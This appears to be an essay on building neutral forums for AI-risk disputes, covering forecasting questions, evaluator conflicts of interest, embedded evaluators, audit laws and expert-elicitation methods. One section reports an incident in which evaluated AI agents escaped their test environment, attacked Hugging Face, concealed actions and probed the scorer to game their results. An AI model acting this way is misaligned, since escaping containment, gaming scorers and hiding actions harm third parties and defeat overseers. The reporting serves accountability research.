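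The best 2030 question was about AI systems taking away people's ordinary freedoms on a large scale, for instance by keeping at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens out of a national election. It had 3.55% of the maximum value of information, compared with 0.28% for the best popular question, which was about success in aligning very advanced AI.

The comparison favours the interviews in one respect. McCaslin and colleagues chose most of their shorter list because early ratings, some from the same eight forecasters, suggested that the questions would be informative. They chose the platform questions for popularity, and the platforms had never tried to maximise this measure of informativeness. The early ratings predicted the later ones poorly, so the advantage may be small, but a fairer test would have filtered both sets in the same way.

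The sample is a bigger problem. All eight raters put the risk of extinction below 1%, and all had taken part in FRI's earlier project. With so few people, one strong opinion can move a question to the top of the ranking, and the researchers acknowledge that this helped the question about lost freedoms. Eleven worried experts also rated some of the questions, but only four to six of them saw each one. Among the questions for 2030, the experts also ranked the lost-freedoms question first. They ranked second a question about AI systems making purchases on their own, which the researchers had picked at random from the bottom half of the early ratings.

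The interviewees were also not representative of the field. FRI found them through its funders and its own contacts, and 13 of the 21 experts put the chance of extinction above 10%. This matters less for collecting questions than for rating them, since anyone can think of a good question. But the panel that rated them consisted of eight sceptics, so its ratings can only show which questions would change sceptics' views, and their accuracy depends on how well the eight predicted their own reactions. FRI proposes to check those predictions when the first questions resolve in 2030.

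## Choosing participants, funders and access to evidence

A forum has to choose its participants as carefully as its questions. This is hard with AI because most people who know frontier models well have some stake in the answer. Employees of AI developers have seen the training data and internal tests, and many own shares in their company. Many researchers elsewhere depend on grants from foundations that already have a view on AI risk. Outside evaluators can examine an unreleased model only if its developer gives them access.

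METR tries to limit these ties, but some remain. It takes no payment for its risk assessments, though it accepts free access to models. In August 2026 it reported raising commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it can pay its staff without the companies' money. But it labels 19 of the 22 assessments listed on its site "Partnership". The other three cover DeepSeek and Qwen models, which are Chinese and which anyone can download.

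The ties are also personal. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that accountants with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Even if so, a company can easily find another accountant. Far fewer people can investigate a frontier model, so a forum that excluded everyone with a tie would lose much more knowledge than an audit would.

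### Ways to limit bias

A forum can recruit equal numbers of committed people from both sides, as the Forecasting Research Institute did with one group worried about AI risk and another sceptical of it. This keeps the experts on the panel, and each side trusts at least half the members. But equal numbers misrepresent a field that isn't evenly split, and people invited as representatives may feel bound to defend their side.

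Judges from other fields, such as statisticians or accident investigators, have no stake in the result and may be more credible to the public. But they know less and would have to learn how frontier models work, mostly from experts who do have a stake. Such judges are best suited to applying an agreed standard to evidence that others have assembled, for example when scoring the severity of a jailbreak.

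Drawing names by lot stops an organiser from filling the panel with allies, though whoever writes the list of eligible people keeps much of that power. Small panels can also be unbalanced by chance. If a fifth of the eligible experts are sceptics, a panel of seven has about a 21% chance of including none of them (0.8 to the seventh power). Drawing separately from each camp prevents this, but someone must decide who belongs to which camp. People can also refuse to serve, and those whose employers restrict what they say are probably the most likely to refuse.

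Disclosure loses the least expertise because nobody has to leave the panel. Readers learn that a panellist owns shares in a developer, but they still have to guess how far the shares influenced her. Recusal goes further by excluding her from matters that affect her interests, but it works badly when developers are rivals. If she owns OpenAI shares and sits out only the questions about OpenAI, she could still gain from a harsh finding about Anthropic, but excluding her from questions about both companies would leave her little to judge.

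Mixed funding means several funders with opposed interests pay for the work, so none can end it by withdrawing. If the funders were five AI companies, their interests would not be very opposed, since all of them want to avoid costly rules. However, funders who distrust one another may agree to pay only for a narrow question that embarrasses none of them.

### The National Academies' rules

The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine appoint thousands of experts a year to committees that advise the government and the public. Their written rules combine several of these remedies. Their *Policy on Composition and Balance, Conflicts of Interest, and Independence* (2021) restricts committee members' financial interests much more tightly than their opinions.

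A person may not join an Academies committee if its work could "directly and predictably" affect her financial interests, those of her spouse, partner or dependent child, or those of her current employer or paying clients. Diversified funds and holdings worth less than $15,000 don't count, but income of any amount does. The Academies may make an exception only if they can't find someone available who has the needed expertise and no conflict. They must then publish the conflict on their website and in the committee's report.

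Strong opinions do not disqualify anyone who remains open to changing them, but the Academies may add members with contrasting views. Members must disclose relevant ties from the past five years, including ties to organisations that have taken a public position on the central issue. They must also disclose their own public statements on that issue.

The table applies these rules to imaginary candidates for a committee on whether a particular company's model is safe to release.

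| Candidate | Result under the Academies' rules |
|---|---|
| Current employee of the company | May not serve, unless the conflict is unavoidable |
| Former employee who still holds $50,000 of its shares | May not serve, unless the conflict is unavoidable |
| Former employee who left three years ago and sold the shares | May serve, but must disclose the job |
| Professor whom the company pays to sit on its safety board | May not serve, unless the conflict is unavoidable |
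| Professor who sits on the same board without pay | May serve, but must disclose the role |
| Researcher at a charity that campaigns against such models | May serve if open to persuasion, but must disclose the job |
| Employee of the foundation that pays for the study | May serve only with unique expertise, no part in the foundation's decisions on the subject, and no apparent threat to the committee's independence |

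The results for the paid professor and the campaigning researcher are the most debatable. The professor may have no strong view about the model, while the researcher's career may rest on the belief that it is dangerous. The Academies' approach has a practical advantage, because a payment is easier to identify than an unwillingness to change one's mind. But some sceptics of AI risk suspect that foundation money shapes research. The rules would only require members to disclose such funding, so these sceptics would have to rely on the Academies to balance the committee.

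Critics have repeatedly complained about how the Academies apply their rules on conflicts of interest and balance. A 1997 law requires the Academies to publish the names of committee members and let the public comment, according to a summary by the federal Office of Research Integrity. CSPI, a consumer group, later examined 320 professionals on 21 committees and reported serious breaches of the rules. It counted any relevant financial tie from the previous five years as a direct conflict, which is stricter than the present policy, which covers current ties.

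BioEdge described an investigation that found that nine of the 19 members of a 2011 panel on chronic pain had current or recent connections to makers of narcotic painkillers. The National Academies stood by the panel's work. Taylor reports in *National Academies Revise Conflict of Interest Policy* that they announced changes to their conflict of interest policy in 2017, after further revelations about undisclosed industry ties. POGO (2021), a group that monitors the US government, still wanted broader disclosure and a public justification for every exception.

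An AI forum with the same rules would probably use the exception often, since few people have the expertise. It could answer POGO's complaint by publishing what expertise it needed and how it searched for someone without a conflict of interest.

### METR's review of the Hugging Face incident

Qualified and disinterested participants also need evidence, which outside evaluators have so far mostly obtained by asking for it. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic gave METR a version of a risk report containing five passages omitted from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR also interviewed key employees for an earlier review, but Anthropic could have refused to provide any of this access.

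The fullest test of voluntary access followed an incident in July 2026. AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. OpenAI invited two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms of their access in unusual detail.

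The two sides agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, how the agents reasoned and whether they hid what they were doing. OpenAI had asked for the seventh, on whether the test itself had encouraged the misconduct. OpenAI also set the period under review, from 26 June to 13 July. The investigators therefore could not cover the agents' earlier use of unauthorised message boards, which began in May, or their continued compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The agreement also left out the company's safeguards, its response, and how training had produced the behaviour.

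OpenAI paid no fee, but it gave the investigators about $400,000 of free use of its models for the analysis. It could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the terms. The investigators could state at the top whether it had removed anything important to their conclusions, and they wrote that it had not, apart from cases marked in the text. Under the National Academies' rules, research support with restrictions on publication is a conflict of interest. Read strictly, those rules might have kept all three investigators off an Academies committee on the same incident because of the free use of the models.

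Wijk and colleagues planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, because the company twice invited them back to fill gaps they had reported. At first they had about 285 transcripts of the agents' work, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of intrusion. On the third visit they received 1,196, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. They then took 100 random messages from the board, looked for the agents that had written them, and concluded that their collection included the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages. This is the strongest part of the review, because they tested whether OpenAI's selection was complete instead of assuming it was.

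The investigators could not question the model behind about 95% of the agents involved, because OpenAI had blocked access to it. OpenAI said its own researchers were blocked too. Nor could the investigators search the company's systems directly. They had far too much text to read, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model behind the other 5% of the agents. It overlooked a large amount of data in one case, and in another it failed to make clear that an agent's action was malicious and deceptive. The investigators caught no outright lies but were not confident that they would have caught them. METR had acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

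Because access was voluntary, the investigators also worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future. They admitted that this worry affected some of their decisions about drafting, editing and redaction, but they stood by their substantive conclusions. Readers can't tell what the report would have contained without that worry.

OpenAI published its own report on the same day. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) compared the two. OpenAI's 37-page report covered the whole episode, and in it the company conceded that it did not learn of its agents' attack until about a week afterwards. METR's 91-page report gave much more detail about how the agents had reasoned and cooperated.

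OpenAI reported that the agents had judged some of their tasks impossible, which seems to have led them to cheat. METR agreed that impossible tasks mattered, but reported that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could make their answers look legitimate. They had no need to steal the answers, because within hours they had found a way to produce them. OpenAI left out the instructions it had given the agents. METR did not reproduce them in full, but reported that they clearly ruled out the shortcuts the agents took.

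The two accounts are consistent, but their agreement is weak confirmation because OpenAI drew partly on METR's findings, and METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and had no mandate to check it. Nobody outside OpenAI verified its explanation of why it had noticed the attack so late.

Readers discussing *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong disagreed about how much credit OpenAI deserved. One refused to call the report independent, since OpenAI could redact it and could decline to invite METR next time. Another pointed out that OpenAI had let the team return twice when the first data proved inadequate. The first commenter is right that the investigation was not a neutral forum, because OpenAI helped set the questions, held the evidence and could edit the published report. But the investigators wrote the report, and they learned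 things about the agents' motives that OpenAI's own report did not explain.

### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September Dario Amodei promised outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" at Anthropic, where they would check the company's safety commitments, report incidents and examine training as well as finished models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. The argument for this access is that some failures happen long before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

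Anthropic acted first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team this access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic also named the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators.

Anthropic chooses its evaluators, but their funding sources differ. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, while the nonprofits it was discussing pilots with would use their own money. Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group, and some evaluators had published an open letter opposing such commercial ties. Anthropic's criteria for independence rule out evaluators who hold equity in the company. Under the National Academies' rules, Accenture's employees would probably be ineligible to judge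 Anthropic, because a harsh finding could lose their employer business.

OpenAI announced its arrangements on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four organisations:

- Apollo Research will send six people for four months to look for signs that models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would detect it.
- METR will study misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training by trial and error, and will also test its monitoring.
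- Transluce, in a pilot that Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* puts at six weeks, will review the company's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models during training.

Goodfire fits the role of examiner least well. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought this looked much like contract work.

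OpenAI kept considerable control over the other assessments. In many cases it approves each member of the visiting team and chooses which employees they may talk to, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but Apollo's published terms support part of the article's account. METR may set its own priorities within the training run, but OpenAI acknowledged that the scope is narrower than METR proposed. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme but concluded that it falls short of what Altman promised. That seems right, since ordinary employees can question colleagues without the company choosing which ones.

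Apollo's terms for publication are more favourable. As Mowshowitz quotes them, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unflattering. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the findings. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's rights to describe the conditions it works under an essential part of the pilot. Readers can then judge how much evidence is missing, although they still can't see it.

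These rights are less useful if employees are afraid to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believed they lost their jobs over how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Whatever the reason, the dismissals may make other employees careful about what they tell evaluators.

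Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges objected that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. A bank can't remove its supervisor for asking difficult questions. The accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September is voluntary, so it doesn't give evaluators the same protection.

### Private verifiers and audit laws

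A bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would require outside testing of the most powerful models. Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor who helped develop the approach, described it in the Washington Examiner in June 2026. The government would license private organisations to test frontier models. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, would work with the White House science office, security agencies and outside experts to decide how much risk is acceptable. The licensed organisations would monitor models continuously and report to CAISI at least twice a year. If one of them found a model too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block it.

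The bill was still a proposal when Hadfield wrote, and in October CNBC still described the evaluators' work as filling a gap left by the lack of federal regulation. The bill's main advantage over embedded evaluators is that a company could not write the standard or end the examination. Hadfield prefers private verifiers to a larger CAISI because adequate tests don't yet exist, and she expects a paid profession to attract the money and talent to invent them.

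Hadfield describes the voluntary state versions as markets that companies opt into. Letting developers also choose and pay their verifiers under the federal scheme could weaken it, because a verifier known to be strict might lose customers. CAISI could counter this by assigning verifiers itself and paying them from a levy on all developers.

Illinois's SB 315 instead requires audits that check whether a developer has done what it promised in its published safety framework. Hadfield wants something closer to a crash test of the model. An audit is easier to carry out, since the auditor can compare records with written promises and doesn't have to invent a test. But it uses the company's own framework as the standard, so a developer that promises little can pass easily. As with private verifiers, an auditor's independence depends heavily on who appoints and pays it.

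Neither approach would make the government disclose its own evidence. As Hadfield describes the Obernolte–Trahan bill, companies would provide information to CAISI, so the bill alone would not have made Commerce publish its evidence during the Fable 5 suspension. A forum that hears disputes between companies and officials needs access to evidence from both, but access arrangements have so far covered only the companies' evidence.

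### Who may examine the evidence

Licensing only a few examiners could shut out people who would notice what those examiners miss. Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at Hugging Face, argued at a panel covered in Harvard Gazette's *Who's in charge here?* that society will probably lose interesting insights if it lets only "20 organizations" evaluate models. He wants the public to be able to report faults, and suggested that companies might escape liability for faults they fix within 60 days.

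The Hugging Face incident gives his argument some support. OpenAI's monitoring missed the attack, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible. But Hugging Face could not have learned from its own records why the agents attacked. Finding out required transcripts of the agents' reasoning, which contained OpenAI's trade secrets and detailed discussion of how to break into computer systems.

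Anthropic makes a similar case for vetted readers. It says some of the information behind its safety decisions could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, so it prefers to show the material to evaluators who then publish their reasoning. The argument is sound for a working jailbreak or a method of making a pathogen, but weaker for commercial secrets, because a company can call almost anything embarrassing commercially sensitive.

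A forum can accept both arguments if it lets anyone evaluate AI but restricts access to dangerous material. Anyone could test released models and submit findings, while a smaller group read the confidential evidence. The vetting for that group should cover financial interests and the ability to keep secrets, but not opinions about AI risk. Each side could nominate one of the readers, so sceptics would not have to rely on a worried evaluator's account of documents they can't see.

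## Running a panel of experts

A forum that tests claims about the future has to ask people what they expect and combine their answers. Researchers call this expert elicitation when the organisers follow a formal method. The method and the formula for combining answers can both change the result, so a neutral forum would have to choose them before anyone answers.

### Four procedures

The simplest procedure is a one-off survey. The organisers send a questionnaire to everyone on a list, and each person answers once, alone. A survey can reach thousands of people cheaply, and respondents can't sway one another. But someone who misreads a question never finds out, and the results go out of date quickly. AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed machine-learning experts in mid-2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), the experts expected AI to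 need years before it could write a high-school history essay.

A Delphi study runs in rounds. Experts answer separately and give their reasons, the organisers circulate the group's answers and reasons without names, and the experts may then revise their answers. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague, and sharing reasons clears up misunderstandings. The largest such study of AI risk, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), put 272 experts through three rounds between September and November 2025. After each of the first two rounds, participants saw charts of the group's ratings and the comments explaining them.

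Delphi studies can produce false agreement when the people furthest from the group drop out, because the remaining answers are closer together even though nobody has changed their mind. In this study, 214 people (79%) completed all three rounds. The later questionnaires were pre-filled with each person's earlier answers, which saved time but made it easiest to leave them unchanged.

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a variant of Delphi in which the experts talk to one another. Each expert first investigates the question and makes a private estimate. The group then discusses the estimates, each expert makes a second one, and the organisers combine the second set. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) uses the protocol to estimate how much AI helps cybercriminals. In one sample question, experts estimate how likely a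 criminal group is to develop a certain kind of malware if it has an AI model that can solve coding tasks up to a stated difficulty.

For each question the expert gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and her confidence that the truth lies within the range. Suppose she answers 2%, 10% and 5%, with 60% confidence. To convert every expert's range to 90% confidence, an analyst can stretch hers by half on each side of the best guess, to 0.5% and 12.5%. Asking for the extremes separately makes people think about how they might be wrong, which reduces overconfidence.

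The protocol is time-consuming. Murray and colleagues needed up to a month of part-time work from each expert to complete a single model of one type of attack. They also tried a simple check that other panels could copy. Before sending twelve estimates to a cybersecurity expert for review, they falsified three of them, along with the reasons given. He objected to all three, which shows that he was not simply approving whatever he received, though one reviewer is a tiny sample.

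All of these procedures usually give each expert equal weight. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that weights experts by their accuracy. Alongside the questions of interest, the experts answer test questions whose answers the organisers know or will soon know. For each question, an expert gives three values, which she thinks the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

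If an expert answers 20 test questions and is well calibrated, about one true answer should fall below her range, nine in its lower part, nine in its upper part and one above it. Her calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. An expert whose results are 1, 8, 9 and 2 scores about 0.83. One whose results are 5, 5, 5 and 5 had ten answers fall outside her ranges instead of the expected two, and scores about 0.0001. Anyone can avoid such misses by giving uselessly wide ranges, so the method also gives a second score that is higher for narrower ranges. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if her calibration score falls below a cutoff.

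Cooke's method works best when the test questions resemble the real ones. Next year's benchmark scores would make good test questions for a panel forecasting what AI will be able to do in 2029. Nobody knows what a comparable question would be for a panel on human extinction.

### Combining the answers

Suppose five experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 50%. Their mean is 15.2% and their median is 5%. A third option is the geometric mean of odds. It converts each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), multiplies the five odds together, takes the fifth root and converts the result back into a probability. Here it gives about 4.0%.

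The three differ in how they treat extreme answers, as becomes clear when one expert changes her mind.

| | Original forecasts | Highest rises from 50% to 90% | Lowest falls from 0.1% to 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 15.2% | 23.2% | 15.2% |
| Median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 4.0% | 6.1% | 2.6% |

The mean of the experts' probabilities depends heavily on the most worried expert and hardly at all on the most sceptical. No single extreme answer can move the median, but using it discards whatever the experts at the extremes know. The geometric mean of odds is sensitive to both high and low answers, though it falls to zero if even one expert answers zero.

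If a law required action at 10%, this panel's answers would trigger it under the mean but not under the other two methods. An organiser worried about AI risk could therefore choose the mean, a sceptical one could choose the geometric mean of odds, and both could defend their choice on technical grounds. If the organiser also publishes the individual answers, readers can check how much the result depends on the method.

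### The persuasion tournament

From June to October 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which tested whether forecasters with opposing views could persuade one another. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and half were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Participants first forecast alone. They then worked online with members of their own group, and later with the other group (*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, 2023). FRI offered rewards for accurate forecasts and for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

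The two groups did not converge. The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at about 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Later writers don't always make clear whose number they are using. Saeri and colleagues attribute roughly 3% to the tournament's forecasters in general, while *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) cites the superforecasters' 0.38%. An official who read only Saeri and colleagues would come away with a figure about eight times higher than one who read only Lohn.

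By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, and FRI checked who had been right. Its summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The best and worst of these groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, and the difference was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public.

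Both groups, however, were badly wrong about AI. The table shows the average probability each group had assigned to the results on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 25.0% | 7.2% |
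| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts did better here, but all four outcomes depended on language models improving faster than expected, so they are closer to one surprise than to four. The experts did worse on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts may expect more of technology in general, which would explain both results.

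An earlier contest also gives reason not to defer much to either superforecasters or experts on the speed of AI progress. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, had forecasters predict AI scores on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks, and progress was much faster than they expected. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), superforecasters underestimated progress by the widest margin, but according to *The AI Risk Spectrum*, experts were further off.

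FRI also compared the accuracy of forecasters with that of two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Individual forecasters did not beat either. Taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, perhaps enough to beat the no-change formula but not the trend. A panel should therefore publish its median next to a trend line, so readers can see what the experts add. The no-change formula did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, and it would also do well on every question about catastrophe until the first one occurred.

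### What accuracy now implies about 2100

FRI had hoped to use short-term accuracy to judge whose long-term views to trust, but it found almost no relationship between participants' accuracy and their views about risk in 2100. The most accurate quarter held much the same range of views as the least accurate quarter, and none of the correlations was statistically significant.

This limits how much Cooke's method could help with the largest question. If accurate forecasters are about as worried as inaccurate ones, giving the accurate ones more weight will barely change the panel's estimate. The 38 questions were also a poor test of judgment about AI, since they ranged from bioweapons to carbon capture.

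Both groups underestimated AI progress, but they did not necessarily underestimate the danger. Faster progress leaves less time for safety work, and a forecaster whose low estimate of the risk depended on slow progress should raise it. Many sceptics, though, think that even very capable systems will remain controllable, and a gold medal in mathematics is little evidence against that. These errors should make people less confident in both groups' figures for 2100, including the 3%.

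More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. The question is easy to resolve, but the answer depends on one man's opinion as well as the state of AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends more frequent tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away, so that forecasters build track records soon enough to be useful.

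### A panel that keeps answering

The tournament's participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared, so their answers are now mainly of historical interest. FRI's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is meant to stay current by asking its experts new rounds of questions.

Saeri and colleagues also suggest asking experts repeatedly, to track how their judgments change as AI systems improve. A continuing panel lets members who underestimated progress in one round correct themselves in the next, and outsiders can see whether they do. As in a Delphi study, though, people who drop out can distort the result. If sceptics leave between rounds, the median risk estimate may rise even though nobody has become more worried, so organisers should also report how answers changed among those who took part in both rounds.

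### The study of 272 experts

Saeri and colleagues asked about a nearer future and a much lower threshold than extinction. Their experts rated 24 risks, from privacy violations to AI-assisted weapons, over the five years to late 2030. For each risk, each expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale intangible damage, such as a global collapse of democracy.

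The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome if organisations and governments took no further measures against AI risk. The highest estimates were 21.5% for dangerous capabilities (abilities such as deception or weapons design, regardless of what causes their harmful use) and 21.0% for the deliberate use of AI in weapons and cyberattacks. With what the study called pragmatic, cost-effective mitigation, both estimates fell to about 12%. Five risks stayed above 10%, and none fell below 5%.

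These numbers are far higher than the tournament's, largely because the definitions differ. The tournament's definition of catastrophe required about 800 million deaths, and Saeri and colleagues report that its estimates for 2030 ran from 0.01% to 0.35%. In their own study, a cyberattack that cost $100 billion and killed nobody would count as catastrophic. They first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after a pilot because some risks already cause more damage than that. Even at the higher level, they worried that the thresholds for financial loss, deaths and damage to democracy might not be equivalent.

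The headline also depends on the percentages being means. The experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe, and a few very high answers can raise the mean well above the median, as happened with the five forecasters above. Fewer than 18 risks might have passed 10% if the team had used medians, which anyone can check in its published data.

Saeri and colleagues warn against inferring a high overall probability from the individual risks, since they did not ask about overall probability and the risks are probably correlated. If 18 risks of 10% each were independent, the chance that at least one would happen would be 85% (1 − 0.9^18). The risks also overlap. For example, an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

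After the rounds, the experts still disagreed widely about the chance of catastrophe, particularly for risks with no historical record, such as misaligned AI and the concentration of power. They also disagreed about who was moderately vulnerable to each risk, which better evidence could help settle. Their disagreements over responsibility were mostly about values. For example, someone who thinks liability should extend to every firm that made a harm possible will assign more responsibility to the companies that supply computing power. Saeri and colleagues suggest that adversarial collaboration, in which opponents design a test together, might resolve some of these disagreements.

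### Who answers and who declines

The study's organisers could track responses among 826 people who were invited directly or nominated by colleagues, and 163 of them (20%) completed the survey. The other 109 or so of the 272 participants (40%) came through a public self-nomination form or the team's professional networks. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk are probably more worried about it than those who ignore the invitation.

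The difference could be large. Suppose the people who accepted put the risk from dangerous capabilities at 21.5%, the panel's figure, and those who declined would have said 5%. The mean for everyone invited would then be 8.3%. Nobody knows what those who declined think, but organisers could estimate it by paying a random sample of them to answer one question.

The definition of an expert can have the same effect. Saeri and colleagues looked for people with experience of identifying, assessing or addressing harms from AI. A researcher who thinks the harms are exaggerated is less likely to have spent years working on them. Participants also rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. Specialists may worry more about their own subject than other people do. The team acknowledged these biases but chose specialists because it thought generalist forecasters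 lacked the knowledge to tell 24 technical risks apart.

The paper lists many of the experts as authors and concludes from the findings that urgent action and binding rules are needed. Participants deserve credit for their work, and their individual answers were anonymous. But a forum that wants sceptics to accept its estimates should publish them separately from any policy recommendations, because an expert may stand by her probabilities without supporting the policy.

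### The objection to single probabilities

Andrew Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), objects to asking experts for a single probability, as these panels usually do. He thinks one number hides how much of the uncertainty comes from randomness and how much from ignorance, and that in AI risk most of it comes from ignorance.

Lohn gives the example of a six-sided die of which someone has seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. She might put the chance of rolling a star at 1/3, since a third of the sides she has seen have one. But she has seen a star on only one of the six sides, so her Belief, in Lohn's technical sense of the evidence in favour, is 1/6. The Plausibility of a star is what remains after subtracting the evidence against it. She has ruled out only the two blank sides, so it is 4/6. The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 represents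 her ignorance. If she saw the other three sides, the gap would close, and her estimate, Belief and Plausibility would all be equal.

The 1/3 is debatable. If she assumed that each hidden side was as likely to have a star as not, she would expect two and a half stars in total and put the chance at about 42%. Both answers are reasonable, which supports Lohn's complaint that a probability given alone doesn't show the assumptions behind it.

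Lohn would have experts divide their confidence into three parts that add up to one: certainty that the catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance. He then calculates the probability as C/(C + N). A worried expert who says 25% might mean C = 0.25, N = 0.75 and no ignorance, in which case she knows what she needs to know and thinks catastrophe fairly unlikely. Or she might mean C = 0.001, N = 0.003 and ignorance of 0.996, in which case she has almost no evidence either way. Lohn points out that a sceptic who says 0.1% could even have the same C as a worried forecaster who says 25%. They would then disagree only about the evidence against catastrophe and how much they don't know.

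Combining such answers is harder than averaging probabilities. Lohn gives the example of two independent experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If the rest of each expert's answer represents ignorance, their combined Belief rises to 32%, because each has supplied separate evidence for catastrophe and neither has offered any against it. If the rest instead represents certainty that no catastrophe will happen, one standard rule gives 4.2%. The rule assumes that their evidence is independent, but most experts on AI risk have read the same papers. Lohn offers a different formula for shared evidence, and concedes that the methods can give strange and conflicting results.

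Checkable numbers are easier to test than measures of Belief and Plausibility, and more useful to regulators. Murray and colleagues note that a prediction that AI will "significantly" increase cybercrime is hard to prove wrong. A prediction that losses will rise tenfold can be compared with the actual losses. Regulators also need numbers to set limits. American aviation rules, for instance, require that failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing happen less than once per billion flight hours. If an expert gives catastrophe a Belief of 0.001 and a Plausibility of 0.997, almost no outcome could show that she was wrong, and a regulator could not tell whether the risk was above or below the limit.

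Lohn recommends that officials keep asking for probabilities and add two questions, one about the strength of the evidence for the event and one about the strength of the evidence against it. These questions are worth adding because they take little effort and could show whether two experts with different estimates disagree about the evidence or about how to treat a lack of it. The panel should still record a probability for every question with a date, for accountability.

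### Language models as panellists

Some researchers want to fill part of the panel with language models. Murray and colleagues gave a model five detailed profiles of cybersecurity experts, such as a practitioner who simulates attacks on large companies. They asked the model for an estimate and reasons under each profile, then averaged the five estimates. The simulated panel's estimates changed sensibly when the researchers made attackers more capable or strengthened the defences, and followed the same trends as those of one of two groups of human experts. However, its estimates of how useful systems that excelled at a hacking benchmark would be to attackers were substantially lower than the human experts' estimates.

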